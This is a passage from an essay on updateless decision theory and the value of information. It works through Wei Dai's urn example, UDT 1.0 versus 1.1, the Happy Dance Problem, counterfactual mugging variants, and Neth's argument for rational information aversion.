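Separation and additivity both hold in Wei Dai's example "Return of Bayes". An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The balls come out one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for that draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. A prediction of 0.5 scores −1 either way. A prediction of 0 or 1 scores 0 if correct and minus infinity if wrong.

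Each order in which the ten balls can come out is a possible world, and all 10! (3,628,800) worlds have the same weight. Before every draw, the world program calls the agent's algorithm, S, with a list of the colours drawn so far. S's task is to return a number for each possible list so that the total score, averaged over all the orders, is as high as possible.

Wei Dai expects S to deduce that the best number is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. That gives 1/2 for the empty list, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as a Bayesian would predict. He also suggests a cruder method, in which S generates many random functions from lists to predictions and calculates the average score of each. S would probably find a function close to the best one this way. Neither method removes any orders from the average, so after a red ball, S still averages over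 the orders that begin with a white one.

The total score in Wei Dai's sample run is about −7.98. The best policy gets this score for every order, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and its ten predictions together always give the actual sequence a probability of 1/252. An agent that ignored the list could score at most −10, by saying 0.5 every time. Seeing the balls is therefore worth about 2 bits to an agent that never updates.

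The reason is easier to see with one red ball and one white. There are two worlds, red first and white first, each with a weight of 0.5. A policy consists of three predictions: p for the first draw, r for the second draw if the first ball was red, and s for the second draw if the first ball was white. Its expected total score is

0.5 × [log₂ p + log₂(1 − r)] + 0.5 × [log₂(1 − p) + log₂ s].

An agent that ignores the first ball has to use the same number on the second draw whatever the first ball was, so r equals s. Its best score is −2, which it gets by using 0.5 for all three predictions. An agent that uses the first ball can set r to 0 and s to 1. It then scores −1 on the first draw and 0 on the second in either world, for a total of −1, so looking at the first ball is worth 1 bit.

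After a red ball, this agent says that there is no chance of another, even though the white-first world still has a weight of 0.5. In that world nobody ever asks for a prediction after a red ball, so r doesn't appear in its half of the formula. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 would lower the expected total by half a bit because of the loss in the red-first world, with no gain elsewhere. (In both urns the agent receives several inputs in the same world, but the proof still applies because each prediction affects the score for one draw only.)

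### Does the agent know the result?

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the updateless agent learns anything. On this view, learning that the corner shop is closed just means ruling out the worlds in which it is open, so an agent that rules out no worlds has learned nothing. It only has a conditional plan, such as going to the supermarket if nobody answers the shop's phone. Nobody thinks that a vending machine knows anything about coins, even though it follows a similar rule, releasing a chocolate bar if someone puts in the right coin.

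Ahmed and Salow's betting computer strengthens this objection, because the bettor gets the full benefit of knowing what the coin is made of without ever finding out. If a conditional plan can give someone the full value of information they lack, the fact that an updateless agent gets the full value of an experiment doesn't show that it knows the result.

In the comments on *UDT agents as deontologists*, the writer, though friendly to the theory, explained that if we picture the agent as caring about consequences in worlds it knows aren't actual, it is hard to think of it as learning anything. The agent keeps taking those worlds into account after it has found out that they won't happen.

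Part of the objection applies equally to agents that update. Gallow states the standard updating rule as a disposition you should have to adopt your prior probabilities conditional on e whenever an experience makes it rational to be certain of e and nothing stronger. Anyone with this disposition already has a rule, derived from the prior, that assigns a response to every possible experience. The response is a new set of probabilities, whereas an updateless agent's policy assigns an act. If merely following a conditional rule prevented an agent from having knowledge, agents that update wouldn't have any either.

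The objector will say that the agent's condition after the observation is what matters, but the observation changes both versions of Ana. Updateful Ana now thinks that the corner shop is probably closed, and she will rely on this in whatever she does next. Updateless Ana now remembers an unanswered call. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* made this point after Wei Dai suggested that an updateless agent has beliefs only about mathematical facts. The commenter said that the agent's beliefs correspond to its state of knowledge, meaning what it has observed, and shouldn't be identified with the prior, which, like the utility function, doesn't update. Wei Dai agreed that one could divide an updateless agent into beliefs and values this way, though he thought that people draw the line in a very different place.

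This also distinguishes the updateless agent from the vending machine and the bettor. The machine can only use the coin to release a chocolate bar, and the bettor never receives the information, because only the computer does. The agent in Wei Dai's urn example receives every colour, combines it with the earlier ones and gives accurate odds on the next ball. If someone rewarded updateless Ana for correctly stating the probability that the shop was closed, she would say 5/6 after the unanswered call, as her updateful twin would.

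An updateless agent can know that Omega's coin landed heads and still give up $100 for the sake of what would have happened after tails. This behavior is the best evidence that the agent doesn't know its observations, but people who lose bets also pay, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't know who won. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes updateless choice in a way that fits this comparison. The agent makes commitments retroactively, judging them by an earlier self's beliefs, because it couldn't have thought through every possible commitment when it first came into existence. A person who loses a bet, by contrast, agreed to it beforehand. That is a fair objection to the agent's reason for paying, but it has no bearing on whether the agent knows how the coin landed.

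An updateless agent can therefore know the result of an experiment in every way that affects its predictions, its bets and its answers to questions. If knowing the result requires giving no weight to the contradicted worlds in any later decision, then the agent doesn't know it, but it still expects 90 from the test in the running example.

### Three pictures of one agent

After a reading of "B", an updateless agent can report that it is probably in world B while still ranking policies with a weight of 0.6 on world A. The 0.6 can't be its current opinion about which world it is in, so we still have to explain what the weight means.

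The agent's choices don't settle this, because they depend only on each world's weight multiplied by its utilities. If worlds A and B had equal weight, and a successful act were worth 120 in A and 80 in B, every policy in the running example would have the same expected utility as before. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* similarly argued that someone who likes bananas twice as much as apples, and is offered a 50% chance of a banana, might as well believe that the chance is 20% and like bananas five times as much as apples. The same commenter imagined splitting you into 1,000,001 copies, with a million in one hotel and one in another. The commenter suggested that your probability of being in the hotel with one copy is 50% if you care equally about each hotel, and close to zero if you care equally about each copy. On this view, a probability is at least partly a measure of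 how much you care about a possibility.

*UDT agents as deontologists* describes three ways to imagine an updateless agent's thinking when it pays Omega. In one, the all-worlds picture, every possible world is equally real and the agent regards itself as acting in all of them at once. The agent sometimes makes things worse in one world to improve the total, and does not care which world that is. The post attributes roughly this view to Wei Dai, but notes that this may be a misreading.

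In the one-actual-world picture, there is a fact about which world is actual, but the agent never comes to care less about the others. After paying Omega, it is pleased that Omega gave it $10,000 in some merely possible world.

The post recommends a rule-following picture, which explains the word "deontologists" in its title. A deontologist in ethics judges an act by whether it conforms to a rule or duty rather than by its results. The agent here cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its present act gets the highest score from a fixed function that its builder gave it. The function contains the prior weights, but the agent no longer treats them as anybody's opinion, just as part of what makes an act right. The agent can accept that its observations have made the other worlds impossible, and it is content to have paid Omega because paying was right.

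The post also argues that nobody could truly mug such an agent, because a true counterfactual mugger would demand utility instead of dollars, and this agent gets all the utility it could want from doing the right thing. After criticism from Vladimir Nesov, the post added that its proposal applies only where the agent's utility function is a weighted sum over worlds. This is the additivity condition again, without which there may be no weights to interpret.

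One commenter objected that the rule-following picture fits any agent, since we can always say that an agent cares only about maximising whatever function it maximises. Another imagined an agent that always takes the first option but has humanlike feelings about the outcome. It would be happy to win a million dollars however it had come to choose the winning option, so what satisfies an agent need not be related to how it makes choices. A third complained that the picture "rounds up the whole agent in an opaque box" and labels its contents the approved way to compute. A commenter also asked whether the claim about true muggings made the agent's decision correct simply by definition.

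The post's writer replied that the picture was never meant to explain the decision theory, and compared it to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which interprets a system's behaviour without making claims about its inner life. The picture's supposed advantage was that it lets us think of the agent as learning which world is actual. If the argument above about knowledge is right, the one-actual-world picture has the same advantage. An agent can learn that the coin landed heads and still care about tails, just as someone can know that a friend has died and still care about keeping a promise to him.

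No behaviour could separate the three pictures. They share the same formal theory, so they assign the same act to every observation, and that includes whatever the agent says if someone asks which world is actual. Nor do they differ on the question of why the agent should spend computing time on finding out. In each picture, the agent's policy calls for different acts after different readings, so the agent has to work out which reading it got. (Even in the all-worlds picture, it needs to know which input it is responding to.)

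The pictures do matter to someone wondering whether to reason this way. In the all-worlds picture, the $100 buys something real in another world. In the one-actual-world picture, it buys nothing that ever happens, so the payer needs some other reason to care. The all-worlds picture offers the most attractive reason for paying but is also the hardest to maintain. As one commenter noted, an updateless agent may keep weight on worlds in which a distant digit of pi has the wrong value, and few people would want to call those worlds real.

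### Should an observation change which worlds count?

In his essay *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski disagrees with the common view that updateful and updateless theories answer different questions, the first about the best act and the second about the best policy. He thinks a decision problem should specify what would happen to any decision procedure put into it. We can then compare procedures by their average results, as long as the problem is "calibrated", meaning that the probabilities we give the agent are accurate for an agent of its kind.

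Demski describes two versions of the requirement. Observation-calibration allows a predictor to consider how the agent would respond to an observation it may never make, as Omega does when the coin lands tails. By this standard, agents that pay Omega do better on average, and an updateless procedure is optimal. Under the stricter version, subjective-state-calibration, Omega may still imagine the agent seeing heads, but the imagined agent must also have accurate probabilities, so it must allow for the possibility that it is imaginary.

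In the equivalence proof's terms, the stricter requirement restores separation. Suppose that after tails, Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent that seems to see heads. The agent now receives the input "heads" in both worlds, so seeing heads no longer contradicts the tails world, and Omega's $10,000 moves from R to the sum for "heads". If the agent gives each world a probability of 0.5 after seeing heads, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 to an updateful agent as well, assuming that a copy inside Omega's prediction cares about the money its original would receive. The 0.5 depends on how the agent should count its copies. Demski dislikes the stricter requirement partly because applying it means taking a position on how to count them.

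On this reading, the updateful agent's mistake was to eliminate a world that its observation hadn't contradicted. Demski prefers observation-calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he can imagine concluding that the two requirements are equally general. He also acknowledges a disadvantage of updateless theories. The decision problem doesn't supply the prior, so the agent has to, whereas updateful theories need only the agent's present probabilities.

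Demski's other argument is about what makes something a single agent. An agent's parts, such as a heart or a shark's skin, generally serve shared purposes instead of fighting one another. He thinks an agent's decisions should do the same, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. An agent that wants, before the toss, to pay if the coin lands heads, but refuses once it does, appears to fail this test.

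Demski leaves room for refusing to pay, however. Suppose the agent is uncertain about what it ought to care about, and we group the possible worlds according to the answer. Demski tentatively requires the agent's policy to be Pareto-optimal across the groups, which means that no other policy does better for one group without doing worse for another. If all the worlds are in one group, the agent is an ordinary updateless one and pays Omega. If heads and tails are in different groups, refusing is permissible, because paying is worse for the heads group. Such an agent wants utility in the real world, so its uncertainty about what to care about includes uncertainty about which world is real. Whether an observation should remove a world from consideration then depends on the agent's values, and evidence alone can't settle it.

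Demski says that he hasn't fully worked this out, and the running example shows that the theory still needs a way to weigh groups of worlds against each other. Running the test and following it yields 85 on average in each world, after subtracting 5 for the test, while doing a without the test yields 100 in A and 0 in B. If A and B are in separate groups, neither policy is better for both, so Pareto-optimality permits the agent to skip the test. Weighing the groups by their prior weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough for the theory to recommend the experiment.

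## How does the agent know that it will use the result?

In the running example, testing has a net value of 85 if the agent then follows the reading, but only 55 if it takes action a whatever the reading. Skipping the test is worth 60. So before it runs the test, the agent has to predict whether it will follow the reading.

The agent doesn't need much confidence that it will use the result. Suppose it thinks it will follow the reading with probability p and will otherwise do a regardless. Testing is then worth 55 + 30p, which is more than 60 if p is above 1/6. It is harder to explain where p comes from. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an updateless agent doesn't know what it will do in every situation, because the purpose of its calculation is to work that out. It has some idea, much as you know that you are unlikely to walk into a wall, and this idea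 is an input to the same calculation.

### One output or a whole policy

The algorithm S in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one output at a time and has to estimate what it would return on other inputs. In UDT 1.1, which Wei Dai published in February 2010, the agent chooses the whole policy and then looks up what the policy assigns to the input X.

Wei Dai explained the change in a passage that he later quoted in the comments on the post *UDT1.01*. In his examples, he had often described S as finding the best overall function from inputs to outputs, but he had defined it as choosing one output at a time. He had assumed that these choices would together form the best function, because S accounts for the logical links between its instances, but then he found an apparent counterexample.

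Someone copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. They get $20 between them if their letters differ and nothing if they match. The result of returning A on input "1" depends on what S returns on input "2", and returning A on "1" doesn't settle that. If copy 1 finds some reason to favour A, copy 2 may well find the same reason, and then they get nothing. Under UDT 1.1, each copy sets its number aside and compares the four possible policies. Two of them earn the $20, and the copies pick the same one as long as they break the tie the same way. Each copy then returns the letter that the policy gives for its number.

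McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the second version as a formula. The expected utility of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over E, the possible histories of all the world programs together, and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, and returns f*(X) when it receives X. If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again.

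Since the mathematical intuition is only a placeholder, a UDT 1.0 agent could also solve the copying problem if its intuition happened to lead it to expect A from copy 1 and B from copy 2, but the theory doesn't explain why it would.

The LessWrong entry gives a simpler case. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent treats the choice it would have made after the other result as fixed, and thinks that choice would be $10 with probability q. Taking $10 is then worth 10q and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent takes $10 if q is above 2/3. It would reason the same way after the other result, so it is right to expect that it would take $10 there too. A UDT 1.1 agent always takes $20.

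### How a worthwhile test can go unused

The running example has the same weakness. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent expects to choose a after either reading. The table gives the expected utility of four combinations of its choices, after subtracting 5 from the combinations in which it tests.

| First move | After "A" | After "B" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and do a | a | a | 60 |
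| Test | a | a | 55 |
| Skip the test and do a | a | b | 60 |
| Test | a | b | 85 |

The agent starts in the top row. If it changes only its first move, it gets 55 instead of 60. If it changes only its response to "B", it still gets 60, because it never runs the test and so never sees a reading. To get 85, it must make both changes, but UDT 1.0 evaluates only one change at a time.

*UDT1.01* compares the versions of an agent in different situations to the players in one large game. Updateless players all want the same thing, but they can still end up in a poor Nash equilibrium, an arrangement that no player can improve by changing only its own move. The top row is one such equilibrium.

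An updateful agent can more easily predict that it will use the result. When it considers what to do after "B", it takes for granted that it ran the test, so it compares 85.7 for b with 14.3 for a and chooses b. Reasoning backwards, it expects to follow the reading, so it tests. The UDT 1.0 agent evaluates its response to "B" using the prior, and if the prior is certain that it will skip the test, both responses score 60. Refusing to update therefore puts this agent at a disadvantage, even though its problem doesn't come from which worlds it keeps.

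Subgame perfection, a requirement from game theory, excludes arrangements like the top row. It requires every move to be best from the point at which the player makes it, even if the game never gets there. According to the LessWrong entry, part of the idea of UDT is to drop this requirement. In its example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off, so subgame perfection rules it out. But if Bob rarely steals from people who follow through, Alice does better overall by being such a person, even if she occasionally has to carry out the threat. Dropping the requirement allows Alice to follow through, but for an agent that chooses one output at a time, it also allows the unused test.

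### Two ways to reach 85

One remedy is to choose the policy as a whole. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the table's rows and picks the last. It doesn't have to predict whether it will use the reading, because it chooses to test and to do b after "B" in the same calculation. It only has to be able to carry out its policy. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, UDT 1.1 allows for an agent that controls only part of its policy and has to gather evidence about the rest. If the response to "B" might be outside the agent's control, the threshold of 1/6 applies again, with p now an estimate of something the agent can't choose.

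Comparing every policy quickly becomes impractical. An agent that chooses between two acts ten times, and sees one of two possible observations between choices, has 1,023 possible situations to plan for and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* argues that there is no general shortcut, because we can imagine, for any policy, an environment that rewards following exactly that policy and punishes any deviation.

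Most experiments don't take place in such an environment. Where separation holds, as it does in the running example, the agent can work backwards from its last choice and make about a thousand comparisons instead. But to find the best response to a reading this way, it has to evaluate each possible response as if it had run the test, even if it currently expects not to.

That suggests the other remedy, which is to give at least a small probability to having tested. If the probability is 1%, doing b after "B" contributes 0.01 × 36 = 0.36 to expected utility and doing a contributes 0.06. The tie is broken in favour of b, and any probability above zero would have broken it. Once the agent expects to do b after "B", testing is worth 85 and skipping is worth 60, so it tests. (Game theorists use a similar device when they suppose that a player's hand might tremble and make an unintended move.)

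Some formal models include this assumption for a different reason. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) require an agent's model of the world to give every available action a positive probability, because the agent can't condition on an action with probability zero. They accept that the model will then be slightly wrong about an agent whose policy is deterministic.

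Giving a choice a small probability isn't enough when the best response in one situation depends on the response in another. In LessWrong's coin example, an agent that thinks it has a 1% chance of choosing $20 after the other result still expects $9.90 from taking $10 and only $0.20 from taking $20, so it has to change both choices together to get the $20.

### The Happy Dance Problem

To compare policies, the agent has to work out what would happen under each one. A policy is a list of conditionals, such as "do b if the reading is 'B'". To evaluate this conditional, the agent has to suppose that the whole conditional is true while leaving open what the reading will be. It can't suppose that the reading is "B" and forget the other possibility, because that would be updating.

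Abram Demski's *The Happy Dance Problem*, which credits its ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant, shows that knowing this is harder than it sounds. An agent may or may not get a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance, which it finds embarrassing. Getting the money without dancing is worth $1,000, getting it and dancing is worth $900, and getting no money is worth nothing. The prior assigns probability 0.5 to no money, 0.4 to money with a dance, and 0.1 to money without one, so the agent thinks it would probably dance if it got the money.

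Dancing doesn't affect whether the money arrives. The policy of dancing is therefore worth 0.5 × 900 = 450 and the policy of not dancing is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so the agent should not dance.

An obvious way to suppose a policy is to condition on the material conditional, the logician's "if M then H", which is false only when M is true and H is false. "If I get the money, I dance" then rules out money without a dance. The remaining probabilities, 0.5 for no money and 0.4 for money with a dance, rescale to about 0.56 and 0.44, so dancing has an expected value of $400. "If I get the money, I don't dance" rules out money with a dance. That leaves 0.5 for no money and 0.1 for money without a dance, which rescale to about 0.83 and 0.17, so not dancing has an expected value of about $167. The agent dances because it has treated the decision not to dance as evidence that it won't get the money.

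This method also gives the wrong answer in the running example. Suppose the agent has already paid for the test, will certainly do a after "A", and is 99% sure that it will do b after "B". It compares its two possible responses to "B" by conditioning on the material conditional for each, such as 'if "B", then a'. Doing b comes out at about 90.0, which is nearly right, but doing a comes out at about 92.5, although it is really worth 60. The agent would therefore do a after "B", even though it had been almost certain that it would use the result correctly. The value for a is too high because the agent thought this response very unlikely, so conditioning on 'if "B", then a' removes almost all the worlds with the less favourable reading, "B".

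### What the agent believes about itself

A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* asked how the prior could expect a dance at all, when an updateless agent would presumably never do one. Demski agreed that this was a serious issue. One defence is that an agent with a fixed prior has no chance to correct such a mistake about itself, as a learning agent would. He didn't find that very satisfying, because being badly wrong about oneself seems a particularly damning failure.

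Giving the agent accurate beliefs about itself doesn't solve the problem either. If the prior is certain that the agent would dance, then under the material conditional dancing is worth $450 and keeping still is worth nothing, so the agent dances. If the prior is certain that it wouldn't, keeping still is worth $500 and dancing is worth nothing, so it keeps still. Each belief is a fixed point, meaning that it makes itself true, and the agent or its designer could select the better one. But Demski points out that an agent comparing fixed points is already using something richer than a probability distribution over actions and outcomes to judge what a policy would lead to.

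He also conjectured that material conditionals would have another problem even then, and the running example has one. If the agent is certain that it would do b after "B", doing a appears worth 93.1 and doing b 90, so it switches to a. If it is certain that it would do a, doing b appears worth 93.1 and doing a 60, so it switches back to b. Neither prediction is a fixed point, so there is no better fixed point to select.

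### Garrabrant's proposal

Garrabrant had earlier proposed another way to suppose a policy: change the prior as little as possible while making the probability of dancing, given the money, equal to one. "As little as possible" is ambiguous because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, depends on which distribution comes first. With one order, the smallest change is the same as conditioning on the material conditional. With the other, which Garrabrant favoured, the probability of getting the money stays at 0.5, and the 0.1 probability of getting the money and not dancing moves to getting the money and dancing.

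This gives the right values in the Happy Dance Problem, 450 and 500. It also works in the running example. The reading is "B" with probability 0.42 whichever response the agent is considering, so doing b after "B" is worth 90 and doing a is worth 60, before subtracting the cost of the test. The comparison no longer depends on what the agent previously expected itself to do.

The objection is that this method never lets a policy affect the probability of the agent's own observations, and sometimes it should. *The Happy Dance Problem* gives the example of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. Omega puts a large sum in the box if it predicts that the agent would leave a smaller sum behind after seeing the large one. A policy of leaving the smaller sum makes a full box more likely, but Garrabrant's method holds that probability fixed. One possible repair is to change the behaviour of every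 instance of the agent at once, including the one in Omega's head, but this requires the agent to know in advance where all its copies are.

No method that uses only the probabilities of the money and the dance can succeed in both cases, because those probabilities can be the same in both. Demski's post therefore introduces "observation counterfactuals", which are facts about what the agent's code would do on an input, whether or not the input arrives. Even if the agent gets no money, it is either true or false that it would have danced if it had got some. The table adds these facts to the Happy Dance Problem and to an invented variant in which Omega tends to give money to agents that would dance.

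| | Money independent of policy | Omega favours dancers |
|---|---|---|
| Money, and the agent dances | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Money, and the agent doesn't dance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No money, but it would have danced | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| No money, and it wouldn't have danced | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Value of the policy of dancing | 450 | 800 |
| Value of the policy of not dancing | 500 | 182 |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, and so is the total probability of no money. The columns differ in how that total is split between agents that would have danced and agents that wouldn't. In the first column, supposing the agent wouldn't dance removes the same proportion of the worlds with money as of the worlds without, so the chance of money stays at 0.5. In the second, it removes most of the worlds with money.

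This explains how an agent can evaluate "do this if I observe that" without updating. The agent makes a supposition about its own code that holds both in worlds where the observation occurs and in worlds where it doesn't, then drops it when moving on to the next policy. But the agent still needs to know how its code is related to the rest of the world. Demski concedes that this information amounts to all the counterfactuals the theory needs, and that the proposal doesn't explain where the information comes from. This omission may not matter much for an ordinary experiment. For example, a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what anyone would do about the temperature.

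### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

Everitt and colleagues studied what happens when an agent makes a series of choices and treats its own actions as evidence. Their agents update on what they observe, but must also decide how to treat their own future responses. Evidential decision theory extends naturally to this setting in two ways. The agent can condition only on its next action or on its entire future policy.

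In their example, the agent may have a parasite that makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. It can see a doctor who will test for the parasite and safely remove it, or it can skip the visit and perhaps meet a kitten later. The parasite has a prior probability of 0.5. Untreated illness has a utility of −10, seeing the doctor has a utility of −4, and petting a kitten adds 1. Skipping the visit has an expected utility of about −5, so seeing the doctor is worthwhile.

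The agent that conditions on its next action sees the doctor, but the agent that conditions on its whole policy turns down this useful test. It may never meet a kitten, but it knows that it wouldn't pet one if it did. It takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, so the doctor no longer seems worth the money.

This agent conditions on the set of histories in which its actions match its policy, which is the material conditional again. Everitt and colleagues consider whether such an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. They answer that it mostly couldn't, because their definition allows only plans that the agent would still favour once it was raining, and the improbable action would usually not be the best one then. An updateless agent using material conditionals isn't restricted in this way, since it never reconsiders its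 plan after seeing rain. That is how the agent in the running example could come to prefer a after "B".

Causal decision theory has only one extension, because a causal agent doesn't treat its actions as evidence about what led to them. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent predicts its next observation the same way whether it considers one action or its whole policy. In their example, the causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten. Causal decision theory earns less than the evidential theories in Newcomb's problem, so they don't conclude that it is correct.

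An updateless agent's choice depends on how it evaluates policies. In the formula used earlier to value experiments, a world's weight doesn't depend on the policy. An agent that treats having the parasite as a feature of the world, with a fixed weight of 0.5, goes to the doctor. But according to the LessWrong entry, UDT evaluates consequences the way evidential decision theory does, and an agent that conditions its prior on its own policy could make the same mistake as the agent that skipped the test.

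Observation counterfactuals don't prevent this. Suppose 80% of those with the parasite would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of those without it. Conditioning on "I wouldn't pet one" lowers the probability of having the parasite from 50% to 20%. Not seeing the doctor then has an expected utility of −2. That looks better than −4, so the agent stays at home, even though its decision about kittens has no effect on whether it has the parasite.

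## When would the agent ignore a result or refuse the experiment?

The agent that stays at home instead of seeing the doctor mistakenly turns down a useful test. But even an agent that evaluates its policies correctly may ignore a result or prefer not to receive it.

Some results are useless, like that of the 60% accurate test in the running example. Other results would change what an updateful agent does, even though the best policy according to the prior has the agent do the same thing whatever the result. An updateless agent should accept such a result but not act on it. There may also be results an agent should avoid receiving, because having them makes it worse off even if it ignores them.

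An updateful agent acts on its new probabilities once it has seen a result, so if it would be better off ignoring the result, often its only option is to refuse to look. An updateless agent can look and then do what it would have done without the result. It has a reason to refuse free information only if receiving the result and ignoring it is worse than never receiving it, or if it doubts that it would carry out its policy.

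### A mugging on both sides of the coin

In one variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. After tails, Omega also pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay after heads. The agent may look at the coin for free before answering.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | −100 | 9,900 | 4,900 |
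| Pay after heads only | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Refuse on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that can't see the coin has to do the same thing on both sides, so it can only pay or refuse. Paying is worth 4,900. An updateful agent will pay too, provided that it treats its act as evidence about the prediction, because paying is then a sign that Omega expected it to pay. (An updateful agent that considers only what its act causes would refuse. It would expect nothing whether or not it looked, so looking would be worth nothing to it.)

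If the updateful agent looks and sees heads, it knows that it can't win the $10,000, so it refuses to pay. If it sees tails, the $10,000 depends on what it would have done after heads. It knows that it would have refused, so it has no reason to pay after tails either. Looking is free, but it lowers the agent's expected winnings from $4,900 to $0, so the agent would pay almost $4,900 to avoid looking.

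The updateless agent pays the $100 after heads and keeps it after tails. Its expected payoff is $4,950, so looking is worth $50 to it. The value of looking can have opposite signs for the two agents even if Omega is imperfect. If Omega's predictions are right 90% of the time, looking is worth −$3,900 to the updateful agent and still $50 to the updateless one.

An agent can still pay on both sides of the coin after looking, and this policy is still worth 4,900. The updateful agent loses this money because it will no longer choose the policy once it knows how the coin landed.

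The updateless agent acts on what it sees here, but a small change to the rules would make it ignore the coin when deciding whether to pay. Suppose Omega pays only agents that it expects to pay whether the coin lands heads or tails. Paying only after heads is now worth −50, and the best policy is to pay either way, for an expected 4,900. Looking at the coin doesn't improve on that, but it does no harm, and the result may be useful for something else. If a bystander offers $10 to anyone who can say how the coin landed, guessing is worth $5 and looking first is worth $10. The agent should look, tell the bystander the result and pay Omega either way.

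### Other people who know what you know

Free information can also hurt an agent when others know the agent has it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point to games in which moving first is an advantage. In these games, the player who moves second does worse by seeing the first player's move.

You and another driver are approaching each other on a narrow road, and each of you can go straight or swerve. If only one of you swerves, the one who swerves gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both swerve, each gets 5, and if both go straight, each gets −50. The other driver has to choose first, out of sight around a bend, and you can have a free camera that shows you the choice in time to respond.

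Suppose you have no camera and the other driver thinks you are as likely to go straight as to swerve. Their expected utility is −20 for going straight and 2.5 for swerving, so they swerve. You can predict this, so you go straight and get 10. If you have the camera and the other driver knows it, they go straight, expecting you to see this and swerve. If you are updateful, you do swerve and get 0, which is 10 less than you get without the camera.

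For an updateless agent, the camera's value depends on what the other driver is responding to.

| What the other driver responds to | Your result without the camera | Updateful, with the camera | Updateless, with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your policy, which the other driver can predict | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The camera alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the other driver can predict your policy, the best policy is to go straight whatever the camera shows, because the other driver will foresee a crash and swerve. Having the camera does no harm, since you can ignore it.

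In the second row, the driver can't predict anyone's policy and assumes that people with cameras swerve. A policy of going straight would not deter this driver and would lead to a crash, so the best you can do with the camera is 0. Going straight with the camera is worth 60 less than going straight without it. The updateless agent therefore refuses the camera, or hides it if it can, since the harm comes from the driver knowing about it.

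### Information that spoils something

Some people would rather not know something because knowing it would lessen their enjoyment. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld give the example of someone on the way to a mystery play, who might pay not to hear who committed the murder.

Strictly, Good's theorem doesn't cover hearing the ending, because it applies only to free experiments. In Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, an experiment counts as free only if neither running it nor getting a particular result changes the utility of any outcome. Hearing the ending changes the utility of the evening, so it isn't free even if nobody charges for it.

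An updateless agent will refuse to hear the ending for the same reason. Suppose the evening is worth 20 to an agent in suspense and 5 to an agent that knows the ending. Hearing the culprit's name and ignoring it is worth 5, because the agent would still lose its suspense. After hearing that the butler did it, the agent still gives its original weight to worlds in which the gardener did it. But its suspense presumably depends on what it expects to happen on stage, and it now expects the butler to be guilty.

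### Doubt about one's own response

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a rational agent shouldn't be certain of this. Whether you will reason well tomorrow is an empirical matter, since you might have a stroke, for example. If you give such failures zero probability and update in the standard way, no amount of evidence of your fallibility will raise that probability.

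In Neth's first example, Ann can bet on the second of two fair coin tosses. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she prefers not to bet. She may see the first toss before she decides. The tosses are independent, but Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy if she looks. In that case, she will be 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first, and she will bet accordingly. By her present probabilities, that bet loses 50 cents on average. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, and she should decline to look.

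In his second example, the information is relevant. The coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that after seeing one toss she should give a probability of 2/3 to getting the same result again. A bet that wins or loses $1 would then be worth 33 cents. Another bet wins $2 or loses $10, which makes it worth −$2 at that probability, but Ann might overreact to the first toss and choose it. If the probability of overreacting is ε, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her overreact by becoming 90% confident. At exactly 90%, the two bets tie at 80 cents, so she would have to be slightly more confident than that to prefer the larger one.)

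Neth suggests that this explains some familiar behaviour. People may avoid a blood test because they might mistake a random fluctuation for a trend, or avoid checking their shares every day because they might react to small movements. Ann's refusal is rational as long as she thinks she might make such a mistake, even if she never would.

Neth assumes that Ann is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts her later choices and takes them as given when she makes the present one. Ye considers a resolute chooser, who follows the plan that looked best before the experiment even if she prefers something else afterward. Ye argues that if you are certain to be resolute, more free evidence is never worse than less, even if you have no idea how you will update. Ann could plan not to bet, whatever the first toss shows. If she is certain to stick to this plan, what she comes to believe about the second toss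 won't change what she does.

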